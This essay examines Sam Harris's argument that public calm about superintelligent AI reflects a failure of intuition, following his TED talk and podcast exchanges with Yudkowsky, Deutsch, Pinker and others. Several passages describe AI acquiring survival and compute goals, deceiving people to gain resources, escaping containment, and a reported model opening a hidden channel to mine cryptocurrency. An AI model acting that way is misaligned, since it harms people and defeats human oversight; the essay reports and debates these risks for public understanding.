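# Sam Harris's argument that public calm about AI is a failure of intuition

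## What Harris argued in his 2016 talk

Sam Harris is an American writer and podcast host with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA. He became known for *The End of Faith*, a polemic against religion. He gave the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* at TEDSummit, a TED conference, in June 2016. He argued that machines smarter than people could destroy us, and that people who hear this, himself included, aren't nearly as afraid as they should be.

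Harris had come to the subject fairly recently. According to the notes to a later interview, This Week in Startups' *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public* (2017), his interest began with a conversation with Elon Musk. In early January 2015 he attended a closed meeting of AI researchers, economists and philosophers in San Juan. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes an evening session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Musk among the speakers. It doesn't list Harris as a speaker, but he is seated at the front in the group photograph.

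That same month, nearly 200 public intellectuals answered Edge.org's annual question, "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" (Bensinger, 2015, *What to think about machines that think*). Harris's reply, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), already contains much of the talk, some of it nearly word for word, including the closing thought that we are building a god. Harris added the complaint about missing fear when he gave the talk.

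TheTVDB, a user-edited database, gives the release date for the video of the talk as 29 September 2016. TED's page for the talk shows more than six million views.

### Two doors and three premises

Harris asked his audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, computer hardware and software stop improving for good. He said intelligence and automation are so valuable that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could cause this, and the damage would have to last "generation after generation". The first door therefore leads to something close to the worst event in human history. Behind the second, improvement continues until the machines are smarter than their makers and begin to improve themselves. They could then quickly leave human ability far behind, a possibility the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

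People might also simply decide to stop. Harris gave that possibility no door of its own and dealt with it, rather briskly, in the second of three premises. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) is possible, or that it is inevitable, has to find fault with one of these:

1. Intelligence comes down to physical systems processing information.
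2. People will go on making their intelligent machines better.
3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris called the first assumption "a little bit more than an assumption". Computers already outperform people at many narrow tasks. Brains, which consist of atoms like everything else, have general intelligence (usually called AGI in machines), the ability to learn and solve problems flexibly across many domains. If one arrangement of matter can do this, he saw no reason why another couldn't. His argument also doesn't require fast progress. It would still hold if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, failed tomorrow, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". (Strictly, the steps must also not shrink too quickly, since ever-smaller steps can add up to a finite total.) Because the argument assumes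 so little about speed, it can't be used to predict when the machine will arrive.

Harris based his second premise on people's demand for intelligence. He said intelligence is either the source of everything we value or what we need to safeguard it. People want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer, understand economies and improve climate science, so they will keep improving AI if they can. Harris said the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull". He offered no other argument against the possibility of a deliberate halt.

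Harris called the third premise "the crucial insight". He described a line of increasing intelligence with a chicken on it, then ordinary people, then John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician who astonished even the best mathematicians and physicists around him. Harris said the line very probably extends far past von Neumann, and that machines smarter than us would explore that range in ways we can't imagine. He thought the premise also explained why our intuitions about risk are so unreliable.

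Harris argued that a machine could leave us behind through speed alone, even if it were no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he supposed that the machine would also think a million times faster. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or about 19,000 years, which he rounded up to 20,000. By the same reasoning, a six-month lead over a rival would amount to 500,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the large assumption that thought speeds up in proportion to the circuits and that the work never has to wait for anything slow, such as a laboratory experiment.

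### From smarter to dangerous

If all three premises are true, superintelligent AI is coming, but they don't establish whether it will cause harm. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, likewise presents them as grounds for thinking superintelligent AI inevitable.

Harris used ants to explain how AI could harm us. We don't hate ants, he said. We step over them on the pavement and sometimes take trouble not to hurt them. But when their presence conflicts with one of our goals, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He worried about a machine so much more competent than we are that "the slightest divergence" between its goals and ours could be fatal, whether or not the machine was conscious. He dismissed armies of malicious robots as a caricature.

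So the case for danger needs a fourth proposition that Harris didn't list, that we might fail at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The ants illustrate what would happen if we failed, but they don't show that we will. The Edge essay addresses this a little more. It says that the problem of guaranteeing a machine's obedience "appears quite difficult to solve", and that even a machine given our values would probably acquire new ones, or at least develop dangerous goals along the way, such as securing its own survival or its supply of computing power.

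Harris also argued that AI could lead to disaster even if alignment succeeds. He imagined that we get the perfect design the first time, an oracle that "behaves exactly as intended". It could design machines that build other machines to do any physical work, powered by sunlight, for little more than the cost of raw materials. This would end drudgery and most intellectual work. Harris said people would be free to play Frisbee and give each other massages, and the whole world could resemble the Burning Man festival. But under the present economic and political order, he expected unprecedented unemployment and inequality, with a few trillionaires on magazine covers and everyone else "free to starve".

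Harris also asked what the Russians or the Chinese would do on hearing that a Silicon Valley company was about to switch on a machine able to wage war with unprecedented power. If being six months ahead amounts to a decisive half-million-year lead, a rival has every reason to act before the machine is finished. Harris thought that "mere rumors" of a breakthrough could make our species go berserk. This part of the talk can hold even if his ant analogy fails. Somebody who thinks alignment will be easy still has to deal with the trillionaires and the arms race, though these dangers come from people holding a powerful tool and might be manageable through politics.

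### The claim about fear

Harris opened the talk by saying that his subject was "a failure of intuition", a failure to detect a certain kind of danger. He said he would describe something he considered "both terrifying and likely to occur", and he predicted that most of his listeners would find it "kind of cool".

Harris asked his audience to suppose he had convinced them that a global famine was likely, through climate change or some other catastrophe, and that their grandchildren, or their grandchildren's grandchildren, would very probably live in it. Nobody, he said, would think, "Interesting. I like this TED Talk." Famine isn't fun, and "death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun". The two disasters in his comparison are roughly as horrible and as distant as each other, so if people feel differently about them, something other than the danger must explain it, such as the AI scenario's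 resemblance to a film. Harris cited no survey or study to support this thought experiment, which relies on a guess about how a comfortable audience would react to news of a famine two to four generations away.

What worried him was that we "seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response". Then he included himself: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk." This admission is better evidence than the famine. A listener who enjoys the talk may just not believe it. Harris did believe it, and the fear still didn't come. His is a clean case of what he meant by a failure of intuition, not sensing a danger that one's own reasoning says is there. ("Detect" is slightly the wrong word, since he had detected the danger perfectly well.)

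In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful or decent to feel it. Calling a response "appropriate" can mean either. An emotion is fitting when it matches its object, as fear matches real danger. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke. Amusement might be fitting because the joke is funny, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

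Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, starts from a standard definition: fear fits when harm to something we value is possible but not certain. Fear is *warranted* when a person has good reason to think such a chance exists, even if they are mistaken. Too little fear can also be unfitting. Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, imagines hearing that a hurricane is about to wipe out his home town, probably killing many of his friends and family, and feeling "only the tiniest twinge of fear". That reaction is too small for its object, and feeling nothing would be wrong for the same reason.

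Harris's complaint is most naturally read as saying that public calm doesn't fit the danger, since he wanted a response "to the dangers that lie ahead". Read that way, it holds only if the danger is real. Even a small chance of disaster can make *some* fear fitting. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz describes a lottery in which drawing one slip of paper in a thousand means losing your most prized possessions and spending three months in solitary confinement, and a degree of anxiety still fits. But Harris wanted a great deal of fear, which fits only if disaster is likely, or at least far from remote. His complaint also applies only to listeners who accept his reasoning, because a person who has weighed the argument and found it weak isn't suffering from a failure of intuition, even if the argument is sound.

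At other moments Harris seems to have wanted people to be afraid because of what fear would make them do, as when he complained that we feel too little "urgency". That needs a different kind of evidence, showing that frightened people would act sensibly, and he gave none in the talk. Fritz argues that almost anyone who felt all the anxiety that fits their situation would be acting against their own interests, because possible bad outcomes are everywhere. So one can, without contradiction, agree with Harris that fear of AI is fitting and still advise people not to cultivate it.

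The talk therefore makes two claims, that AI is dangerous and that we are bad at sensing this sort of threat, and Harris moved between them so easily that they can sound like one. D'Arms, interviewed in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (Scarantino, 2016), points out that when people argue over whether backing down from a fight is shameful, counting how many of them feel ashamed won't settle it. Likewise, a poll showing that nobody worries about AI wouldn't settle whether it is dangerous. And a proof that the danger is real wouldn't show that calm people have faulty intuitions, because many of them may never have heard the argument. Harris could even be right that we sense such threats badly but wrong that AI is dangerous.

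### Two reassurances, and what he asked for

Harris said that one of the things that frightened him most was what AI researchers say when they want to be reassuring. He said they most often argue that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years off, so there is no need to worry yet, an argument he called "a total non sequitur". He quoted one researcher, without naming him, who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Harris called this the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it".

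His reason, which he stated twice, was that we have "no idea how long it will take us" to create the conditions for building such a machine safely. The objection is reassuring only if superintelligence will take longer to arrive than we need to prepare for it, and a large estimate of the arrival time can't establish that when the preparation time is unknown. He also said that fifty years isn't long. He showed the audience fifty years in months, and compared that with how long the iPhone and *The Simpsons* had been around.

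Harris borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. An alien civilisation sends a message: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." We would hardly just count down the months until the mothership landed. The analogy is a very good reply to people whose only argument is the delay, because it keeps the fifty years and calm still looks absurd. It is a weaker reply to people who doubt that anything is coming, because the aliens have announced their arrival and given a date.

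The other reassurance was that machines will share our values because we'll graft them onto our brains and become, in effect, their limbic systems (brain structures involved in emotion). Harris allowed that this might be the safest path, but observed that people usually want the safety concerns about a technology "pretty much worked out before you stick it inside your head". His more serious objection was that building a superintelligence on its own is probably easier than also completing the neuroscience needed to join it seamlessly to a human mind. Companies and governments that believe they are in a race, with the world as the prize, will do the easier thing first. So even if the merger would work, it is likely to come too late.

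Harris said he had no solution "apart from recommending that more of us think about it", and he gave the audience no advice on how to become more afraid. He wanted something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the atomic bomb. He thought superintelligence would inevitably be built, and he wanted the project to study how to avoid an arms race and how to build the machine "in a way that is aligned with our interests". He thought this was urgent because we probably get only one chance to set the initial conditions of a machine that can change itself, and even if we get them right, we will still have to absorb the economic and political consequences.

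## How the claim developed in his podcast conversations

Harris kept returning to AI on his podcast, called *Waking Up* at the time of the talk and later renamed *Making Sense*. In November 2016, about two months after TED released the video, he interviewed Stuart Russell, whose analogy of approaching aliens he had borrowed for the talk. Harris told him that the talk's main point was how hard it is to take the danger seriously emotionally, even for people who accept it intellectually. He added that he still had sceptical thoughts himself.

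The first remark limits the claim to people who already agree with the argument, which the talk had left vague. The second makes his own case less clear than it seemed in the talk. Someone who is mostly convinced but keeps hearing objections may feel little because he still partly doubts the argument. Such doubt would make his calm much easier to explain, though it wouldn't make it appropriate.

Several later conversations add little on this point. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, appeared in August 2017, and the points a listener recorded in *Notes* concern the benefits of superintelligence, the difficulty of containing it and Tegmark's three stages of life. In March 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed existential risk in general. The topics listed in Making Sense's *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2019) include "moral illusions" but not AI. Russell returned in March 2023 with Gary Marcus,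 a cognitive scientist critical of current AI. The topics listed in Making Sense's *The Trouble with AI* (2023) are mostly ChatGPT, misinformation and methods of control.

### No fire alarm

Harris's February 2018 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky added the most to the argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment and published the full transcript in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. Harris asked how people would begin to take safety seriously as artificial general intelligence came close. Yudkowsky expected them to ignore the problem until it was far too late because, as he had already argued in an essay, "there's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence."

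Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm matters less for informing people of a fire than for letting each person know that everybody else knows, so that they can all walk out without losing face. People who can see smoke coming under a door will often stay in their seats if the others in the room look calm. Each hides his own worry to avoid looking foolish and takes everyone else's composure as evidence that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Harris agreed that an alarm "overcomes embarrassment".

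An AI alarm in this sense would be an event that made it respectable to be frightened. Yudkowsky thought no AI result would ever do that, because people can always read a result either way. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess and Go in about a day without studying human games. He said something like that might appear five years before the end of the world, or fifty. Nobody can tell which, so a colleague can always ask why you're acting so panicky.

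Yudkowsky also didn't trust experts' sense of how far away general AI was. Senior researchers who weren't worried tended to say that they had no idea how to build a general intelligence, and concluded that it was very far off. He replied that two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them had said powered flight was fifty years away. He told a similar story about the physicist Enrico Fermi and the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He picked both cases because the experts had been too pessimistic, and a fair sample would also include technologies that took far longer than their builders expected, such as fusion power. But he was arguing only that not knowing how to do something is very little evidence about when somebody will do it. "It could be 50 years away," he said. "It could be two years away."

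Yudkowsky then asked people who would rather worry later, "What's your business plan?" He wanted to know when they would start, what would trigger it, what they would do then, how long it would take, and what would happen if it took slightly longer. Anyone without answers, he said, was using the delay as an excuse. It's a good question because a sincere person could answer it by naming in advance the result that would make them start, and then keeping to it.

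When Yudkowsky returned to the podcast in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, to discuss their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he had an example of how such promises can turn out. In the conversation, transcribed in StationLM's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), he recalled people assuring him years before that a dangerous AI could be kept in a fortress on the moon, which somebody could blow up if anything went wrong. The assurance was easy to give, since the people giving it weren't going to pay for the fortress. Harris observed that companies instead seemed to release their models to millions of people as soon as the models were plausibly useful. Yudkowsky added that the hardware was connected to the internet even during training, before any safety tests.

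Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument is rather different from Harris's own explanation, although the two men readily agreed. Harris thinks people don't feel the fear, whereas in Yudkowsky's smoky room at least some people feel it and hide it. If Yudkowsky is right, a credible public signal could lead many people to voice worry they already feel. If Harris is right, the same signal might make worry respectable and still leave most people unmoved. Pluralistic ignorance also can't explain why Harris himself wasn't afraid. He had announced from a TED stage that machines might destroy us, so he had no embarrassment left to overcome.

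Near the end of their conversation, Harris asked what Yudkowsky could briefly say to someone who had listened for two hours and still felt nothing. Yudkowsky said his thesis was about how fast general AI would gain power once it existed, called this a computer science issue, and recommended a paper he had written on it, without trying to frighten them. Earlier he had explained why the danger doesn't fit people's existing stories about AI. People who admire intelligence can easily imagine an enormously powerful machine, but they can't see why something so clever would spend its time making paperclips, his stock example of a worthless goal. Those who think of computers as lifeless tools can accept the paperclips but not that a tool would become so powerful. The danger Yudkowsky described requires both the power and the worthless goal. If that's why it feels unreal, waiting for it to feel real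 is a mistake, and someone could accept the argument and work on the problem without ever being scared.

### Why well-informed people stay calm

Harris found the experts' calm harder to explain than the public's, since experts can't have missed the argument. He suggested to Yudkowsky that many of them quietly assume general intelligence requires "the wetware of a human brain". Yudkowsky was reluctant to accuse them of this and said that many sceptical researchers would call it a straw man.

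Yudkowsky thought AI researchers' daily work misled them. A researcher can spend a month trying to get a program to draw the digits from zero to nine and still not quite succeed. To that person, a deceptive AI sounds like a machine that somebody has worked very hard to make deceptive, and it's difficult to see why anyone would. The researcher isn't picturing a machine that can learn about anything it looks at, including people, and that works out for itself that people give more resources to a machine they believe is nice. "They're not imagining enough changing simultaneously," Yudkowsky said. This explanation is more generous than Harris's. It also suggests that researchers might change their minds if they watched a program pick up abilities that nobody had laboriously built into it.

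Bostrom returned to the podcast in September 2024, and Making Sense's *AI Utopia* (2024) lists "why smart people don't perceive the risk" among the topics. According to the machine-written summary in Summify's *AI Utopia*, the explanation offered was that the experts had different intuitions, not that they lacked intellect, and Bostrom remained mystified. That explanation restates the puzzle more than it solves it, because one still needs an argument to show whose intuitions have failed.

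Soares offered a simpler explanation in 2025. He had spent years arguing with people in Silicon Valley, and he cited the old saying that it's hard to convince a man of something when his salary depends on not believing it. After ChatGPT appeared, policymakers wanted to talk to him too. He had a book's worth of arguments ready, but to his surprise they said the short version made sense. Harris had opened the same conversation by promising to diagnose why people's intuitions about AI are "so bad", but the policymakers' intuitions seem to have been fine, which is mild evidence against him. However, policymakers who ask for a meeting about AI risk aren't a random sample, and they could have told Soares that his argument made sense without feeling afraid.

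In April 2026 Harris talked to Tristan Harris (no relation), who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and helped make *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media. Sam Harris said he still had "no theory of mind" for people who know the technology well and aren't worried about any of its risks, from unemployment to loss of control. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris said he thought some of them were lying, and that some were building bunkers while they promised abundance. He said others had businesses that depended on selling optimism. If he's right about those people, their calm is either faked or motivated by money, and their intuitions may be sound.

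The two men also discussed Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, who for years gave little weight to worries about alignment and then became, in Harris's estimate, about as worried as Yudkowsky. Harris was baffled that Hinton hadn't seen the problem earlier, since Hinton hadn't really acquired more information. Harris recalled Hinton explaining that the time horizon had suddenly collapsed, which had always struck Harris as a non sequitur. That seems unfair, because learning that progress was faster than he expected did give Hinton new information. It bears directly on whether there's enough time to prepare, which Harris himself tells people to consider.

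Tristan Harris then described his own change of mind. At a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) around 2015, he was annoyed that everyone was obsessed with AI, because he thought the technology was nowhere near dangerous. In January 2023, friends inside the AI companies told him that a huge jump in capabilities was coming, and he started to worry. Both he and Hinton seem to have been able to feel the danger, but they reacted only when it looked close because they had thought it was a long way off.

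### Concern without a comforting argument

Harris probably stated his claim best in a December 2025 episode in which a colleague questions him, transcribed in StationLM's *More From Sam* (2025). The colleague said he was much less scared of AI than he had been earlier in the year, because he now believed the problem would be so big that people would deal with it quickly. Harris, who didn't have even that reason, said he was still struck by how hard it is to stay concerned even when you haven't found any rational argument that should comfort you.

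This argument is stronger than anything in the talk, and it doesn't depend on the famine comparison or on a guess about how a TED audience feels. If a person's concern fades while his reasons for it stay the same, the fading is no evidence that the danger has shrunk. Listeners can also check the argument against their own experience. If they were once alarmed about AI, no longer are, and learned nothing in between, Harris's description fits them.

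In 2016 Harris had blamed the calm on the entertainment value of the disaster. He still did, but now he added that the benefits of AI are "very compelling" too. AI might cure diseases and end drudgery, while nuclear war has no such appeal, and Harris thought this made the threat of AI strangely elusive. (He allowed that synthetic biology is a bit like this as well.) The addition makes his explanation broader, because the benefits could appeal to people who have never enjoyed a film about robots. It also slightly weakens the charge of faulty intuition. Someone who feels both hope and fear about a technology that could go very well or very badly is responding to both possibilities, and may just have the proportions wrong.

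Then he compared AI with the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Harris said they put the chance at about "one in 10,000". He said people leading AI development now put the chance that the technology will destroy us at around 20 per cent, yet they continue to develop it. If the physicists had believed the risk was even 10 per cent and gone ahead with the test, we would think it monstrous.

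His figure for Trinity is probably too high, which would make the real contrast larger than the one he drew. The usual figure comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying he would have stopped the work if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, maintained that the calculations had ruled out the catastrophe altogether.

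Harris was less careful with the AI figures. He didn't name anyone who had given the 20 per cent figure, and within a few minutes he had also called the situation "coin-toss land" (50 per cent) and compared it to rolling a six (about 17 per cent). The physicists could calculate from what they knew of nuclear reactions, while the AI leaders are giving a personal judgement. But Harris said he was setting the true probabilities aside and was shocked by what the people in charge believe about the risk as they take it, a point that doesn't depend on the exact figures.

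The comparison is mainly about the recklessness of developers, but Harris connected it to everyone else by complaining that we can't manage an emotional response even after hearing such odds. A fairly ordinary reason might be that when a man says his product has a one in five chance of killing everyone and goes back to work the next morning, his listeners may decide from his composure that he doesn't mean it, much as the calm faces in Yudkowsky's smoky room reassure the people there.

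### Fun, films and getting used to it

Tristan Harris thought that people mostly lack the facts. In the April 2026 conversation he described a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that, while still in training, had opened a hidden channel to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency. He asked what share of the world's leaders had heard of it. Sam Harris guessed that the share was minuscule, but said there was also "a barrier to internalizing any of these examples with the appropriate emotional response". He said there's nothing fun about being told that radioactive waste has contaminated your land and you can't live there for 10,000 years, whereas stories like the Alibaba one tend to make people laugh.

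The contamination comparison is weaker than the famine comparison Harris used in 2016. The famine was a future disaster, like the AI one, but the contamination has already happened to you, so it naturally feels different.

Tristan Harris wasn't sure that people find the danger fun to think about either. He suggested that science fiction has desensitised people, so that they treat AI as a movie, and he asked whether anyone really enjoys thinking about being killed by robots. Sam Harris had just said that he did. This time he changed the subject and said that people can't break free of the logic of the arms race, above all the fear of losing to China. That explanation is separate from a failure of intuition, because a person who thinks that slowing down would hand the world to an authoritarian government may be quite frightened of AI but more frightened of that outcome.

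Tristan Harris also compared *The AI Doc*, a new documentary in which he appears, to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima, he said, but people hadn't faced what a nuclear war would mean until they watched the film. President Reagan wrote that it left him depressed. Sam Harris has often used nuclear war as an example of a danger that we find properly frightening, but by this account the public had lived with it for decades without feeling much fear. Perhaps people go numb about any catastrophe that threatens them for years without happening. If so, AI is less of a special case, and the fun of killer robots explains less of the public's calm than Sam Harris thinks. A film can also sometimes make people feel the danger.

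Tristan Harris wanted a film to create common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows the danger and knows that everyone else knows it. Without it, he said, a worried person has a private and almost alienating experience, surrounded by people who aren't behaving as if the world is about to change. Yudkowsky had made a very similar point eight years earlier.

In July 2026 Harris offered another explanation, habituation. The psychologist Paul Bloom had reminded him of the talk and its line about AI being too cool to worry about, and Harris asked what had surprised Bloom most in recent years. Harris's own answer, in StationLM's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), was how quickly people stop being surprised. Under the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people talking to it by text can't tell it from a human being. Harris had expected this to be a landmark, and thought that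 meeting such a machine would be unsettling. Then chatbots could do it, and "nothing happened". He compared it to having a calculator. Bloom had written in a book published in 2023 that AI couldn't hold a conversation as people do. Then ChatGPT came out and did it, and he too was amazed at how fast everyone got used to it.

Harris had already used the example of the Turing test with Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, when he said that the landmark had lasted about five seconds. The example is weak evidence that people fail to sense danger, because a machine that can chat isn't necessarily dangerous, and getting used to harmless things is sensible. It is much better evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction that no AI result would work as an alarm. People had treated the test as the sign that machines had caught up with us for some seventy years, but it didn't become socially acceptable to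 panic when machines passed it.

Over ten years, Harris expanded his explanation for the lack of fear from entertainment to include the appeal of AI's benefits and the speed at which people adapt. His evidence hardly changed, and still consisted of his own reactions and his assumptions about everyone else's.

Harris did tell Bloom about one occasion when he felt some fear. His daughter had shown him that chatbots couldn't handle a request for a number below 1,000 spelled with the letter A. (There isn't one, at least in American English.) They tried it in voice mode and kept laughing as the bot gave wrong answers and apologised. Then Harris thought he heard its tone change, as if it were losing patience, and the hair on the back of his neck stood up. He told the story partly as a joke about annoying the robots. Still, he was reacting to a slightly irritable tone of voice, which is very different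 from the danger he had spent ten years trying to feel.

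## Reasons given for staying calm, and Harris's replies

Many of the people Harris has argued with say they're calm because they've considered the danger and found it small, or no worse than dangers we already live with. If their reasons are good, their calm is not a failure of intuition.

### Machines as children

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation, gave Harris the most optimistic of these arguments in December 2015, six months before the talk. Harris has since summarised it as the view that greater intelligence brings better ethics, while admitting that he might be misstating it. Deutsch's argument is more qualified in the transcript Harris published in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016).

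Deutsch started from the universality of computation. Given the right program and enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, and he counted the brain as such a computer. So an AI couldn't have thoughts that humans are unable to have even in principle. It could have more knowledge, speed and memory, but he expected brain implants eventually to give people the same advantages. He saw an AI as a person who would grow up in our culture, and the fear of losing control of it as the old worry about "wayward teenagers". He thought that shackling such minds would slow the growth of knowledge and probably cause a slave revolt.

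Deutsch considers morality a kind of knowledge, which people improve by correcting its errors. We're born with certain desires and aversions and soon start to change them, as when someone with an inborn fear of heights takes up parachuting. A machine that could create knowledge would have to decide what to do next, so it would need a morality. It would start with ours, because we have no other culture to give it, and would change it where it saw a way to improve it. On this view a superintelligence wouldn't stay fixed on making paperclips.

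Harris replied that teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents can do 20,000 years of scheming in a week. Deutsch said that they would first have done one year of thinking, and by then they would want to take us along. Harris then asked what would happen if superintelligence were easier to build than the implants. (He later used both points in the talk.) Deutsch thought it implausible that superintelligence would be easier, but said that at worst it would be like meeting our own descendants from 20,000 years ahead, whose values might wrongly seem horrible to us.

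Harris had the stronger argument in this exchange. A superintelligence with different goals might take our bodies apart for the atoms, which our distant descendants can't do. He added that it might not be conscious, in which case there would be nobody to enjoy whatever it built. In his gradual story, Deutsch also assumes that the machines would want to bring us with them, which is the point in dispute.

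Harris finally asked whether any deep principle rules out the nightmare. Deutsch said no, and that people have done things of that sort before. Harris replied that this is "a much, much weaker claim" if the aim is to tell people they can sleep at night. Deutsch agreed that we might fail to keep civilisation stable, with or without AI. He thought it rational to fear this, since people who aren't afraid will do too little to stop it. So Harris's most optimistic critic doesn't really defend calm, though he thinks AI deserves no special fear.

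### Intelligence without ambition

A more common reason for calm is that a machine can be intelligent without wanting anything. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (late November 2026), Shermer introduced an interview with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker thinks it doesn't. He had explained why around the end of 2023 in a conversation with Deutsch hosted by Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker said that a system's goals are separate from its computing ability, and he gave a thermostat as a simple example of a system with a goal. In his view, a powerful computer could serve us forever unless somebody programmed it to want autonomy.

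Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and now studies the brain, expressed a similar view on Harris's podcast in 2021. He compares intelligence to a map, which can show you how to get somewhere but has no wish to go. Our drives come from older parts of the brain, and he sees no reason to copy those parts into a machine. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a guest in 2023, considers the fear a category error. He argues that AI isn't alive and will no more decide to kill us than a toaster will.

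Harris's ant analogy is a good reply to Andreessen, because the builders who destroy the ants bear them no ill will. A machine could likewise harm us without malice if its goal conflicted with ours and it could pursue that goal despite our objections. Hawkins's map analogy is a better defence of calm, because a map has no goals. But people use maps to get somewhere, and AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so it matters whether people can give machines the right goals.

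Pinker thinks making AI safe is ordinary engineering. He told Walker that nobody adds brakes and a steering wheel to a finished car as a safety measure, because doing what the driver wants is part of what a car is. He said an AI that cured cancer by exterminating humanity would be a bad product, and he found such scenarios "preposterous". Walker objected that a race rewards whoever cuts corners, so the most reckless developer matters more than the typical one. Pinker replied that advanced systems need large networks of people, whom companies and governments can constrain. He said we don't know who will win the contest with malevolent users.

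Harris's reply to all this is that we probably get only one chance. Cars became safe over many years of crashes. Deutsch recalled in the same conversation that an early steam locomotive killed a member of parliament, and the railways carried on and improved. Pinker expects us to discover the real problems of AI by building particular systems and seeing what harm they do. That is sensible if people can still fix the problem after the first serious failure. Much of the disagreement is about whether they could do so with superintelligence, and Harris thinks they might not be able to.

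Pinker's reason for calm also conflicts with Deutsch's, so a person can't consistently accept both. Deutsch argued that a creative machine can't be obedient. Someone designing a machine in 1900 to find new sources of electricity wouldn't have thought to include the properties of uranium, and a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch believed that values work the same way, and that a machine unable to revise them would hit a dead end. Pinker answered that a machine could need unlimited knowledge without needing unlimited goals. If he's right, nothing makes an intelligent machine's values improve, and Deutsch's teenager might grow up to value paperclips. If Deutsch is right, Pinker's contented servant either isn't creative or won't stay a servant.

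Others are calm only about extinction. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Harris can accept nearly all of that, because he also warns about trillionaires and an arms race, which are dangers of the same kind.

### Whether any progress is enough

In his talk, Harris put chickens, ordinary people and John von Neumann on a single line of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, objected on Harris's podcast in 2017 that intelligence isn't one scale. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither can be placed above or below us on that line.

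*It's not Intelligence*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, makes a similar objection directly to the talk, separating computation, inventiveness and agency. Computers keep getting faster at computation, but people who have used a word processor for twenty years still have to wait for it. Inventiveness depends partly on what is already available. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody could make him a strong boiler. Agency doesn't come in degrees, so no machine could be a million times more of an agent than we are. A machine could also have some of these abilities without the others. If fast, inventive machines don't need agency, people can use them as tools, and a rebellious AI would have no advantage over us.

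Harris's argument doesn't depend on a single scale, though. He told Deutsch he was imagining a system that "exceeds us in every way", but his argument only requires a machine that is better at whatever decides a conflict. The blogger's last point is stronger, but it assumes that people's tools would work as quickly and as well under human direction as the rebel machine does without it.

Harris's claim that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone" is harder to defend. Suppose machines are one unit short of human ability and gain 1/2 a unit, then 1/4, then 1/8, with each gain half the last. After *n* steps they have gained 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than 1, so they improve forever without reaching human ability. If they had started 0.9 of a unit behind, the same gains would have taken them past us on the fourth step.

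Shrinking gains don't always behave like this. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the machines pass us on the third step and eventually pass any level, though gaining ten units takes more than 33,000 steps. So Harris must also assume that the total of all future gains has no ceiling at or below human ability.

Harris's third premise, that we stand nowhere near the peak of intelligence, concerns what kinds of mind are possible, so it doesn't show that progress will continue. Progress could still level off far below the peak if researchers run out of ways to improve AI. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this sort of doubt about the singularity hypothesis, which predicts an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that a single slow step can hold up all the others. The singularity hypothesis is a stronger claim than Harris's, which allows for very slow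 progress, but anyone who says that *any* progress is enough still has to answer Thorstad's objections.

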